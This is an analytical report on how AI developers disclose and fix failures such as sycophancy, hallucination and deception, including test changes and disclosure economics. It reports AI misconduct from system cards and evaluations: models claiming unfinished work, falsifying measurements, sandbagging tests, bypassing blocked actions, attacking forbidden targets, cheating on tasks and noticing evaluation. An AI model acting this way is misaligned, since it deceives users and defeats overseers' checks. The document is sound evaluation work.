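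These tests complement OpenAI's and partly measure sycophancy, because a model that knows the right answer may still go along with a user's mistake. According to the summary, Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on "nearly every" measure of honesty. Any exceptions are worth looking up in the card itself, since they could show where progress had stalled.

The two companies' results can't be compared with each other, so outside tests are valuable even when they are narrow. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer doesn't change the score, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Only three models in the original study scored above zero, meaning the others gave more wrong answers than right ones. Google's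 Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13 on a scale from −100 to 100. It answered 53 percent of the questions correctly, but on the rest it gave a wrong answer 88 percent of the time instead of declining.

Newer models have replaced all of these, but the 88 percent shows how much a hallucination rate depends on its definition. OpenAI's SimpleQA rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, while Artificial Analysis counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions that the model doesn't answer correctly. By the second definition, the hallucination rate of gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA would be 89 percent instead of 40, and that of gpt-5-thinking-mini would be 33 percent instead of 26. OpenAI's rate measures how often a user will get a false answer, but the other is better evidence of whether a developer has trained its model to admit ignorance, because it measures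 what the model does when it doesn't know.

### Grading the record on hallucination

OpenAI's record reaches the fourth row of the scale of evidence, training aimed at the failure. It wrote that reducing factual hallucination was one of its focuses in training GPT-5, both when the model browses and when it relies on memory. Results from the small models best support this claim. General progress often improves factual scores, but gpt-5-thinking-mini had slightly less factual knowledge than o4-mini and gave 65 percent fewer wrong answers, so something other than greater knowledge must have caused the improvement.

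The grade is firmer than the one for sycophancy in that OpenAI has continued to measure hallucination into September 2026, usually testing the older model alongside the new one. It is weaker on training, because OpenAI described how it turned sycophancy scores into a reward signal, but its hallucination section has no comparable account.

OpenAI doesn't reach the fifth row, because none of these hallucination tests comes with a score that would stop a release. It also doesn't disclose the staff or computing power behind the work, which the sixth row requires. Anthropic belongs in the third row because it compares several models on the same tests. Its description of honesty as a core aim of training is too general to move it up.

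The record makes it very unlikely that OpenAI neglected hallucination completely. But it doesn't show that the remaining errors are intractable, since gpt-5-thinking declined only about one in nine of the SimpleQA questions it couldn't answer correctly, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini declined two in three. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. It may have found that the same training made the larger model less useful, or it may have preferred a model that guesses.

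## What a disclosed fix says about the work behind it

OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5 to hallucinate less but said little about how. When a developer does describe a fix, the type of fix gives a rough idea of the work involved, because some types take an afternoon and others take months. However, a fix that sounds elaborate can take little work, and a quick fix can still be the right one.

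### Seven types of fix

The table lists common fixes, roughly from least to most work. The costs are estimates for typical cases, since developers rarely publish them.

| Fix | Typical cost | How specific it is to one failure | How an outsider could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Hours or days, since the old model exists | Not specific; it also undoes the update's improvements | Compare answers before and after |
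| Edited system prompt | Hours to write, days to test | Can target one behavior but may affect others | Read the prompt, if the developer publishes it |
| Output filter | Weeks to build, then computing power for every check | Specific to what the filter detects; the model stays the same | Compare the model with and without the filter |
| Added training data | Days or weeks to write or select examples | Can target one failure | Try new questions unlike the examples |
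| New reward signal | Weeks to build a grader and balance it against other signals | Targets one failure but can disturb others | Use a test with a different grader |
| Purpose-built training environments | Weeks or months to build tasks, simulated tools and graders | Targets one failure in chosen settings | Test the model in other settings |
| Changed pretraining (the initial learning from text) | Months, plus the cost of training a new model | Rarely specific | Almost impossible without the data |

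The order can change once a fix is in use. A filter may be quick to build, but it costs money for as long as it runs. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring of all external use that involves tools, at what it called "significant compute cost". Other safeguards outside the model cost almost nothing to run. Once ChatGPT has used a connector, such as one that reads a user's email, OpenAI lets it open only stored copies of web pages, so a malicious instruction in the email can't make it send private data to a live site.

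Changes to pretraining can also sound like more work than they were. OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment partly to the composition of its pretraining data, but doesn't describe what it changed. OpenAI was training Astra anyway, so the extra work may have been filtering some of the data, which takes far less effort than training a new model just to fix one failure.

OpenAI considers system prompts a weaker tool than post-training, but in one of its own tests, written instructions reduced unauthorized transactions almost as much as replacing the model did. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which specifies when the model should ask the user before acting. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0 percent of cases without the policy and 7.4 percent with it. Astra, a new model with new training, made them in 6.8 percent of cases without the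 policy. The policy had less effect on leaks of private data, reducing Sol's rate from 14.1 to 8.8 percent, while Astra's rate was 4.3 percent without it. The policy's effect probably also depends on earlier training, since OpenAI trains Astra to follow it and may have done the same with Sol.

Fixing a failure by editing the prompt is not a sign of neglect if the edit works. There is more reason to worry if the developer never tested the edit, or if the failure returns and the developer just edits the prompt again.

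### Training GPT-5 to admit failure

The GPT-5 card's most detailed account of a fix concerns deception. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have finished tasks or taken actions when it hadn't. OpenAI explained that a model can learn this during reinforcement learning, because the grader sometimes mistakenly gives a high reward to a confident false answer.

An invented example shows why the fix needs special tasks. Suppose a task is impossible, and the grader mistakes a bluff for a solution 30 percent of the time. If a passing answer earns one point and an honest admission earns nothing, bluffing earns 0.3 points on average, so training favors it. Giving half a point for an admission would reverse that. But on a normal task that the model can solve 40 percent of the time, trying earns only 0.4 points on average, so the same half point would favor giving up. The developer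 therefore has to know which tasks are impossible, which is easiest if it creates those tasks deliberately.

In three settings where earlier models had deceived users especially often, OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't do the task. It gave the model coding tasks with an obstacle, such as missing network access or a job too large to finish. It disabled tools such as web browsing or made them return errors. It also removed something the request depended on, such as an image the user was asking about.

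Some of this work is easier than the phrase "purpose-built training environments" suggests. Deleting an image from a question or switching off a search tool is trivial. The coding obstacles took more thought, and OpenAI's test covered 11 kinds of them. Finding out where o3 deceived people was probably harder than building the tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks it built, how long the training took or how many people worked on it.

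The results below are OpenAI's, except that the last column and the conversion of AbstentionBench scores into failure rates are simple arithmetic.

| Test | Resemblance to the training | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in coding tasks | Close | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Broken browsing tools | Close | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Questions about missing images | Close | 87% | 9% | 90% |
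| Representative ChatGPT conversations | Partial | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |
| AbstentionBench (failing to decline) | Loose | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The improvement is largest on the tests that most resemble the training. The first three tests reproduce the three training settings, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, whose questions are unanswerable for many different reasons, most of the problem remained. That doesn't prove the training failed to generalize, because some of these questions are also harder to recognize as unanswerable. For example, a false premise can be harder to notice than an error returned by a tool.

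The fourth figure is the most useful for ordinary users. OpenAI used another model to read the written reasoning behind a large set of responses and flag deception. In a separate check, 81 percent of this monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84 percent of the deceptive cases. Deception fell in every category but one, in which gpt-5-thinking more often left out sources it was instructed to cite. Deception fell by more than half in realistic use, which is a substantial improvement, though other differences between o3 and GPT-5 may have contributed.

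An outside evaluation by Apollo Research supports this mixed picture. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3 but still submitted falsified measurements to auditors, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing capabilities. These situations are very different from a missing image. The training may have helped with them too, but it didn't remove the problem.

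OpenAI's deception results don't include how often gpt-5-thinking gave up on tasks it could have done. That would be an obvious check for the kind of over-correction that Anthropic reported with sycophancy.

Even so, this is stronger evidence of effort than OpenAI's reward signal for sycophancy, because readers learn what the model practiced and can see how far the improvement spread. OpenAI cut the rate of false answers about missing images from 87 percent in o3 to 9 percent in the next model, four months later, so the problem was probably not intractable.

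### Tests built after the training

A developer can't have trained a model on a test that didn't exist yet. OpenAI built several tests for Astra after training finished, and identified them in a revision of the system card six days after release.

One of these tests begins just after an automated reviewer has blocked one of the model's actions. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. In another test, the model meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. These tests measure respect for restrictions rather than honesty, so their scores aren't comparable with GPT-5's. But they are better evidence that training carried over to new situations than testing a model on missing images after training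 it on them.

OpenAI was also specific about how its training related to a test it developed after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden route to an answer in the surrounding test system. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI wrote that it hadn't built training tasks to imitate this test, although it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions elsewhere. A similar statement of one or two sentences would have made the GPT-5 deception results much easier to interpret.

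A late test can also mislead because the model may recognize it as a test. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 50.6 percent of samples at the highest setting. According to OpenAI, Apollo therefore didn't consider low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence either way. Britain's AI Security Institute also built a new test and got worse results. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The institute is still investigating whether Astra realized that the exercises were simulated. If Astra behaves the same way in real use, training had left a problem that a clearer instruction mostly fixed.

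### A fix with a stated input

OpenAI's October 2025 update for users in distress is a rare case of a developer disclosing some of what went into a fix. OpenAI said it worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent.

We can't tell how much work the 170 experts did without knowing their hours. If each spent an hour reviewing answers, the total was about one staff-month, but if each spent a week, it was more than three staff-years. One possible comparison is the GPT-5 card, where OpenAI reported that more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours attacking the model, or about 12 hours each. At that rate, the 170 experts would have contributed roughly one staff-year. These estimates leave out OpenAI's own staff, who may have done most of the work.

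The results suggest that the problem was fairly tractable. OpenAI deployed the update only seven weeks after the version it used for comparison. Bad responses fell by about 90 percent on its deliberately difficult mental-health test, but the claimed reduction of 65 to 80 percent is probably a better guide to typical conversations.

It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from the experts. Of the 13 safety categories OpenAI tested, 12 improved, including several unrelated to mental health, such as requests for personal data, so the update seems to have included other safety work. It may also have made the model slightly less accurate, since wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 49 to 52 percent. With about 4,000 questions, that rise is probably more than noise.

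The addendum gives the number of people involved in the work on users in distress, but doesn't explain whether OpenAI added training data, changed a reward signal or did something else. OpenAI's account of GPT-5's deception training describes the method but not the people. Either kind of detail is useful, but a reader would need both to judge whether an effort was large and well directed.

### A promised fix that is hard to trace

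A developer may also admit a problem and promise to fix it later. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main had become worse at following the instruction hierarchy, the rule that system instructions outrank those of the company building on the model, which outrank the user's. In one of OpenAI's two tests, a user tries to extract a secret from the system instructions; in the other, the user tries to make the model say "access granted" when those instructions forbid it. OpenAI wrote that it would "follow up with a fix".

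The October addendum, OpenAI's next card for ChatGPT's default model, included no instruction-hierarchy result. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored nearly perfectly on two tests of malicious instructions hidden in emails and tool results. That is a related problem, but a model can ignore a malicious email and still let a user override the system instructions.

The evidence is clearer that OpenAI worked on the problem in general. In a later post, OpenAI described training tasks built to teach a model to rank instructions by how much it should trust their source. OpenAI said this training made models follow safety rules in system prompts more closely and resist hidden malicious instructions better. By September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra withstood 99.99 percent of the automated attacks in its instruction-hierarchy tests.

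OpenAI therefore probably solved much of the problem in its newer models, at least against the attacks it knows how to generate. But Astra is a different model, evaluated on a different test, so its score doesn't show whether gpt-5-main ever got the promised fix. OpenAI may have repaired that model without publishing the result, or replaced it instead. The promise is hard to check because it had no deadline or target score.

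Another promise in the same card is easier to track. OpenAI said it would particularly target threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, two categories in which gpt-5-main had become worse. In the October addendum, OpenAI repeated both tests on the old and new versions. Bad responses about sexual exploitation fell from 21.5 to 9.0 percent, while those involving threatening hate speech barely changed, from 22.0 to 20.9 percent. Because OpenAI published both results, readers can see that the promised improvement on threatening hate speech was still mostly missing.

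### What a controlled trial adds

None of these disclosures isolates the effect of a fix. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its deception training. In a study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents looked for fixes to ten failures. The agents started with one model, changed only its training and tested it again, so the study is better evidence of how hard a failure is to fix.

The agents worked in a loop. Four surveyed the published research. Five others proposed fixes and wrote a short paper on each before seeing any results, so that they couldn't rewrite the explanation afterwards. A monitor checked that the code matched the paper and didn't use test questions or copy a stronger model's answers. The agents then trained a small open model, and a separate program scored it. Every result went onto a shared leaderboard for the other agents to build on.

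Chen and colleagues scored each fix by calculating what share of the gap to a perfect score it closed on each test, then taking the geometric mean of those shares (multiplying the n shares together and taking the nth root). A fix that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall, and a fix that leaves one test almost unchanged is penalized. For example, GPT-5's training closed 64, 82, 90 and 16 percent of the gap on the four deception tests other than the ChatGPT conversations. The ordinary average of these shares is 63 percent, but their geometric mean is 52 percent.

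Work on each failure took about 150 half-hour attempts, or roughly 75 hours on one high-end chip, plus the cost of the agents. The best fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly reduced the failure in Petri, an automated audit that generates new conversations. In a separate experiment, 12 agents worked for a week on a 72-billion-parameter model and reduced all ten failures together.

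The results differed greatly between failures. On sycophancy, two comparison runs with the full set of tools closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap, far less than the agents' average on deception and close to the bottom of the study's range. So sycophancy seems to have been one of the harder failures to fix with this much effort. But these were single runs on one small model, and a poor result on one test may have pulled down the geometric mean.

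All ten chosen fixes also lowered scores for following instructions, and five of them, including the one for hallucination, lowered them by 9.5 to 12 points. A developer might reasonably refuse to ship a model with that side effect. Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

The researchers also limited the study to models that had plenty of room to improve and failures that public tests already measured. They didn't test whether the fixes would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through. They caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance, though none of these attempts became a reported fix. An earlier version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's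 *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made a broader claim in its title. They later dropped "Reliably" and specified "Well-characterized" failures.

That narrower title is more accurate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks that are hard to supervise, automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. It is easy to check whether a chatbot refuses to say "access granted", but much harder to check whether it is too agreeable over months of personal conversations, and a trial with a narrow definition of sycophancy wouldn't settle that.

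Within those limits, a successful trial sets an upper bound on how hard a failure is to reduce. If agents can remove most of a measured failure in two days, a developer that claims the failure is intractable needs to explain why its case is different. Side effects or the scale of its models might be good reasons.

The study also led to a rare hint about the scale of commercial training. Anthropic wrote that the agents' fix for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which used just over 2,000 examples, was about 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's production alignment procedure. If that ratio refers to the number of examples, the production procedure used around 30 million. That figure would cover all of the model's alignment training, and the company doesn't say how much of it addressed sycophancy or hallucination.

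Developers could publish small controlled trials. OpenAI says in the GPT-5 card that it tested another safety method, training models to give safe partial answers instead of refusing outright, both in "internally controlled experiments" and by comparing GPT-5 with o3. A similar experiment on deception would train two copies of a model, one with the impossible tasks and one without. If developers published the difference, along with the computing power used and the fixes that failed, outsiders would learn more about how hard the problem is than they would from another comparison between two different models.

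## What missing and discontinued results mean

A developer may never publish a score for a failure, or may publish one and later stop. Economists have studied a similar question since the early 1980s, which is what buyers should conclude when a seller says nothing about a product's quality.

### When readers should assume the worst

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that buyers should sometimes assume the worst when a seller withholds information. Suppose developers' sycophancy rates are 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent, all equally common, and every developer knows its own rate. If nobody published anything, readers would assume the average, 30 percent, so developers at 10 and 20 percent would gain by publishing. The average among the rest would then be 40 percent, so those at 30 percent would publish too. That would raise the average to 45 percent, and those at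 40 percent would follow. Only developers at 50 percent would have nothing to gain by publishing, so a reader who saw no score could safely assume 50 percent.

The argument holds only if developers can't lie about their scores, publishing itself doesn't hurt them, and readers know they have a result. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 what happens when disclosure itself hurts the seller, and Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when the seller may have no information to disclose. The table adds each complication to the example separately. In the third column, publishing itself hurts a developer as much as if readers thought its rate was 12 points higher. In the last column, half of all developers never ran the test, and readers can't tell which ones.

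| Actual rate | Free to publish, everyone has a result | Publishing is costly | Half have no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| 20% | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| 30% | Publishes | Silent | Publishes |
| 40% | Publishes | Silent | Silent |
| 50% | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| **What readers should assume from silence** | 50% | 40% | 34% |

Even developers with an ordinary result stay silent when publishing is burdensome. If some developers have no result, those with bad results can stay silent too, because readers can't tell the two groups apart.

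### Why silence about AI models is ambiguous

Both complications apply to system cards. Readers rarely know which tests a developer ran, and Reuel and colleagues note that developers report such inconsistent sets of evaluations that the gaps are "extremely difficult to define". Many readers also won't notice that a topic is missing from a 200-page document, so the developer may face no consequences for leaving it out.

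Disclosure can have real drawbacks. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI said it had left out some of its defenses against hidden malicious instructions because attackers adapt to what they know. Its public account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna summarizes an internal report that OpenAI says contains details that could help attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a much less convincing reason to withhold results on sycophancy or hallucination, since knowing how often a chatbot flatters people doesn't help anyone attack it. Publishing the test questions could spoil the test, because they might end up in training data, but a developer can publish a rate without the questions. The more likely drawbacks are bad publicity, lawsuits and the staff time required.

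Silence about a failure can therefore mean that the developer did no work on it, got bad results, or did useful work and didn't report it. In the last column of the table, 71 percent of the silent developers never ran the test and 29 percent are hiding a bad score. A customer might treat this silence as only mild evidence against the model, because an untested model is average in this example. Someone judging effort should count it more heavily against the developer, because failing to test for a known problem is itself a sign of neglect.

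### Reporting the best of five tests

Selective disclosure means publishing some results and withholding others in a way that favors the publisher. It can mislead readers even if every published number is accurate.

Suppose a developer runs five sycophancy tests on an old model and a new one, and the new one is no better. The measured change on each test is pure chance, averaging zero with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 3 points. If the results are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one test shows an improvement. If they also follow a bell curve, the best of the five will on average show an improvement of about 3.5 points, or 1.16 standard deviations. A developer that reports only that test will appear to have made progress.

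| Tests run | Expected best result, in standard deviations | Apparent gain if the noise is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |

A competitor that truly improved its model by 2 points and reported the average of all five tests would look worse than this developer. Checking for statistical significance helps only partly, because at the usual threshold an unchanged model has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a falsely significant improvement on one test, but a 12 percent chance of showing one on at least one of five.

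The gain shrinks if the tests overlap. If the results have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the expected gain is about 2.5 points. Dropped tests matter mainly because a developer can repeat this selection with each release. If it picks the best of five tests afresh each time, four releases in a row will show gains of about 3.5 points each, 14 points in total, for a model that never changed. If it had to report the same test every time, the expected gain after the first release would be zero.

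Choosing how to score a test allows the same kind of selection. METR estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and didn't consider any of them robust. A reader who saw only one couldn't have known how much it depended on the scoring.

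### Why developers drop tests

A developer may have good reasons to stop reporting a test. The test may have become too easy to show differences between models, its grading may be faulty, or a newer test may cover the same behavior better. A developer may also drop a test because the score got worse, or because a new test has no earlier scores to compare with the latest model's. Both kinds of reason can be present at once, since people look hardest for faults in a test after a bad result.

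Advance notice is the clearest sign that a developer changed tests for a legitimate reason. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of requests for forbidden content, and that it planned to stop publishing those results soon. It had built a harder test from conversations resembling real use, and it reported results from both tests for both the old and new models. In the GPT-5.1 card that November, OpenAI reported results from the harder test and explained that the earlier one was relatively saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show much.

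The new test also made OpenAI look worse, because it exposed GPT-5's declines on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. A company that wanted to hide problems would hardly have dropped a test with an almost perfect score for one that revealed two problems.

Another case looks more suspicious. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card includes tests of whether one model can detect certain behavior by reading another's reasoning. GPT-5.4 did substantially worse than GPT-5 on two groups of these tests, and OpenAI traced the declines to tests called Anti-Scheming and Memory. It then said it would leave both tests out of future cards until it had fixed them.

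OpenAI dropped exactly the tests that went badly, as a self-serving developer would, but it also published the declines, read individual results and explained what it thought had gone wrong. In the Memory test, the model receives a hint and the monitor has to detect whether the hint influenced it. The monitor often correctly noticed the model using the hint in its reasoning, but the grader counted this as a false alarm because the hint hadn't changed the final answer. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't fully rule out another explanation, that the model exaggerated its use of the hint.

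This explanation is plausible and unusually detailed, though readers can't tell how much notice OpenAI gave. The announcement is in a section that OpenAI updated on April 24, 2026. The day before, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.5 card that it had already stopped using both tests internally. An archived copy of the March version might show whether the announcement came first. Whether OpenAI brings back the repaired tests is a better check of its good faith. Six months after the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI's discussion of individual results in the Astra card mentioned neither test.

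### Rescoring older models

Even when a developer announces that it has replaced a test, outsiders need to see how older models do on the new one to follow the trend. This is particularly true for OpenAI's models, since OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. The warning is fair, but it means readers depend on the comparisons OpenAI chooses to include.

A model's score can be lower than its predecessor's because the developer changed the test. HealthBench tests health advice with 5,000 realistic conversations. In March 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 63.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 62.6 percent for GPT-5.4. In April, it adopted a new version of the test and began adjusting scores for length. GPT-5.5 scored 56.5. OpenAI also rescored its older models, and GPT-5.4 got 54.0, so GPT-5.5 was 2.5 points better, though it looks six points worse if you compare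 the scores first published on the two cards.

In the rescored results, GPT-5, by then more than eight months old, scored 57.7, slightly above GPT-5.5. In its commentary, OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 only with GPT-5.4 and describes an improvement. Because the table goes back to GPT-5, readers can see that the improvement only partly reversed an earlier decline.

The table below compares five changes to OpenAI's tests.

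| Test | Reason given | Notice | Old and new versions shown together | Older models rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forbidden-content test | Nearly perfect scores | In advance | Yes | Yes |
| Older jailbreak test | A harder test was available | With the change | No | Yes, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 |
| Anti-Scheming and Memory | Faulty grading | Unclear | No replacement | No replacement |
| HealthBench scoring | Long answers could inflate scores | With the change | Partly: scores with and without the length adjustment | Yes, back to GPT-5 |
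| Test of getting around an automated reviewer | Only that it was "slightly updated" | With the change | Yes, in different parts of the card | Yes, GPT-5.6 Sol |

Even a slight update to a test can change a model's measured failure rate. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 5 percent on the first version of the automated-reviewer test and 7.3 percent on the updated one. If OpenAI had run the updated version only on its new models, readers would have compared their results with Sol's 5 percent instead of its 7.3 percent.

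By these standards, OpenAI usually handles changes to its tests fairly well, but it stopped reporting the sycophancy score without explanation. This doesn't prove the results were bad, though the omission is harder to put down to habit because OpenAI clearly knows how to retire a test properly.

### Corrections can be selective too

OpenAI's change log records that it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22 but doesn't list the old scores. Vellum, a software company, had reported a launch score of 63.4 on the benchmark's version for clinicians, and the corrected score is 64.7. The correction therefore increased Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 to 4.2 points.

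An upward correction isn't suspicious by itself, but staff are more likely to look for mistakes behind a disappointing score than a pleasing one. In the GPT-5.5 card, the score for handling hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI investigated and traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. It left the low score in the table and added a note, which is better than quietly replacing it. Still, a developer that investigates only bad scores will gradually remove the errors that lower its scores and keep those that raise them. Anthropic's small downward correction for Claude Opus 4.6 is more reassuring because it shows that someone was checking a good result.

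### A model without its own card

Sometimes results are missing for a whole model. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card of its own. The card published with the release covers GPT-5.4 Thinking, and its introduction doesn't mention the Pro version.

OpenAI had earlier explained why it didn't repeat the safety tests for the Pro version of GPT-5. That version was gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses extra computing power to work in parallel, and OpenAI called the gpt-5-thinking results "strong proxies" for it. In April 2026, OpenAI was slightly more cautious about GPT-5.5 Pro. It still generally relied on the GPT-5.5 results, but tested the Pro version separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, found this acceptable in most cases.

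Readers lose little by relying on a proxy to judge effort. If the two versions share the same underlying model, they also share the training against sycophancy and hallucination, so a second set of scores would add little evidence about that work. A proxy is less reliable for judging how the Pro version behaves, because the amount of computing power used for an answer clearly affects the results. OpenAI found that Astra's factual improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol were larger when the models had little time to reason. Since July 2026, OpenAI has reported some results as curves across different levels of reasoning instead of single scores.

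The method of combining parallel attempts could matter too. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10 percent of its answers, and a Pro setting writes eight answers and chooses one. If it always chooses a flattering answer when there is one, the user will see flattery 57 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of the eight is flattering. If it avoids flattery whenever it can, the user will almost never see any. OpenAI hasn't said in these cards how its Pro versions choose an answer, so this is only a possibility, but running the existing sycophancy test on the Pro version would settle the question with little effort.

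The GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 cards explain why results are missing. One sentence of explanation in the introduction to the GPT-5.4 Thinking card would have told readers whether OpenAI skipped the tests for GPT-5.4 Pro or ran them without publishing the results.

### How common the gaps are

Two projects have tried to measure missing disclosures across the industry. In one, the AI Transparency Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues used a program to find and grade public documents about 50 models. Out of 200 points in each category, the models lost 148 on deception, 124 on hallucination and 116 on child safety.

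Sycophancy is worth only two points per model. Even if none of the 50 developers had written anything about it, the total loss would have been 100 points, less than the loss for any of those three topics. A ranking by points lost therefore can't show whether sycophancy is the worst-documented failure.

The exercise cost less than $3, which makes it easy to repeat but also suggests a fairly shallow search. A grade of "absent" means the program didn't find anything, so some of the gaps may be mistakes. The paper also says its scoring system has 23 subsections, but its table lists 36. The results are better evidence of a broad pattern than of any one developer's record.

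The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, because the researchers added questions and graded several companies for the first time. The two averages are therefore hard to compare, for much the same reason as scores from different system cards.

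The two projects rate xAI very differently. It was among the leaders in the Atlas, at around 80 percent, but shared last place in the 2025 index with a score of 14. Many of the index's questions cover topics such as training data, computing power and how people use a model after release, while the Atlas gives more weight to safety tests. A company's transparency score therefore depends heavily on which missing disclosures the graders count. The entry for a specific failure is more useful than the total score for judging a company's work on that failure.

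Neither project can easily detect a discontinued test, because both look at what developers have disclosed about a model at one time. Reuel and colleagues include a field in their evaluation cards for whether a benchmark is still in use, retired or replaced, but their software can't fill it in automatically, and the field is hidden unless someone volunteers the information. They also found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the documentation their system checks for, so even tests that developers still report are often hard to interpret.

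### Limits on what outside evaluators can publish

Outside evaluators could fill some of these gaps, but they may need the developer's permission to publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and that METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

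There is no sign that OpenAI abused this right, and checking for trade secrets is a reasonable condition for giving outsiders access. But under such an agreement, Dye's problem applies to the evaluator's silence as well as the developer's. If METR had published nothing, readers couldn't have told whether it had found nothing, had never done the evaluation or had failed to get approval.

Brundage and colleagues describe this as a general pattern. Developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. METR's footnote is an example of such terms. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, so the two accounts are not entirely independent.

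Limited access can also leave unintended gaps. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. It wanted to compare how often different models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, but it couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 instead, according to the Astra card. Since the card explains this, readers don't have to wonder whether someone left out the comparison with Sol because it was unflattering.

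METR knew from its own tests and from incidents OpenAI shared that Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehavior. It found these findings somewhat reassuring, because they suggested OpenAI could detect such problems and was willing to report them. If a future model showed far less misbehavior, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Checking for that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a normal evaluation before release doesn't provide.

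## Comparing stated priorities with resources

Developers routinely say they take safety seriously. Outsiders can compare those statements with what a company spends on safety and what it gives up for it, such as time or sales. OpenAI and Anthropic don't state in their system cards how much staff, money or computing power they devote to sycophancy or hallucination, so outsiders have to use indirect measures.

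| Measure | How an outsider gets it | Main source of error | Can it isolate one failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Company statements, news reports | People change teams or work on several problems | Rarely |
| Vacancies | Count job advertisements | One advertisement may fill several posts or none | Only if the advertisement names the failure |
| Publications | Sort a company's papers by topic | Companies choose what to publish, and some papers take far more work than others | Yes, for published research |
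| Computing power | Public pledges, accounts by staff | Outsiders don't know the total or how the company divides it | Almost never |
| Spending | Announced budgets and grants | Announced money often goes to outsiders | Sometimes, for grants |
| Delays accepted | Compare planned and actual dates | Companies rarely announce the planned date | Only if the company gives the reason |
| Revenue given up | Look for refused contracts or withdrawn products | Outsiders don't know what the company would have earned | Only if the company gives the reason |

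Most of these measures describe safety as a whole. A company could double its safety staff without assigning anyone to sycophancy.

### Staff, papers and money

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) illustrates how little companies reveal about staffing. The institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine AI companies, and seven experts graded them. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. None of the 37 indicators specifically covers work on sycophancy or hallucination, although some of the benchmarks test honesty and calibration. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which is unrelated to how hard it works on existing failures.

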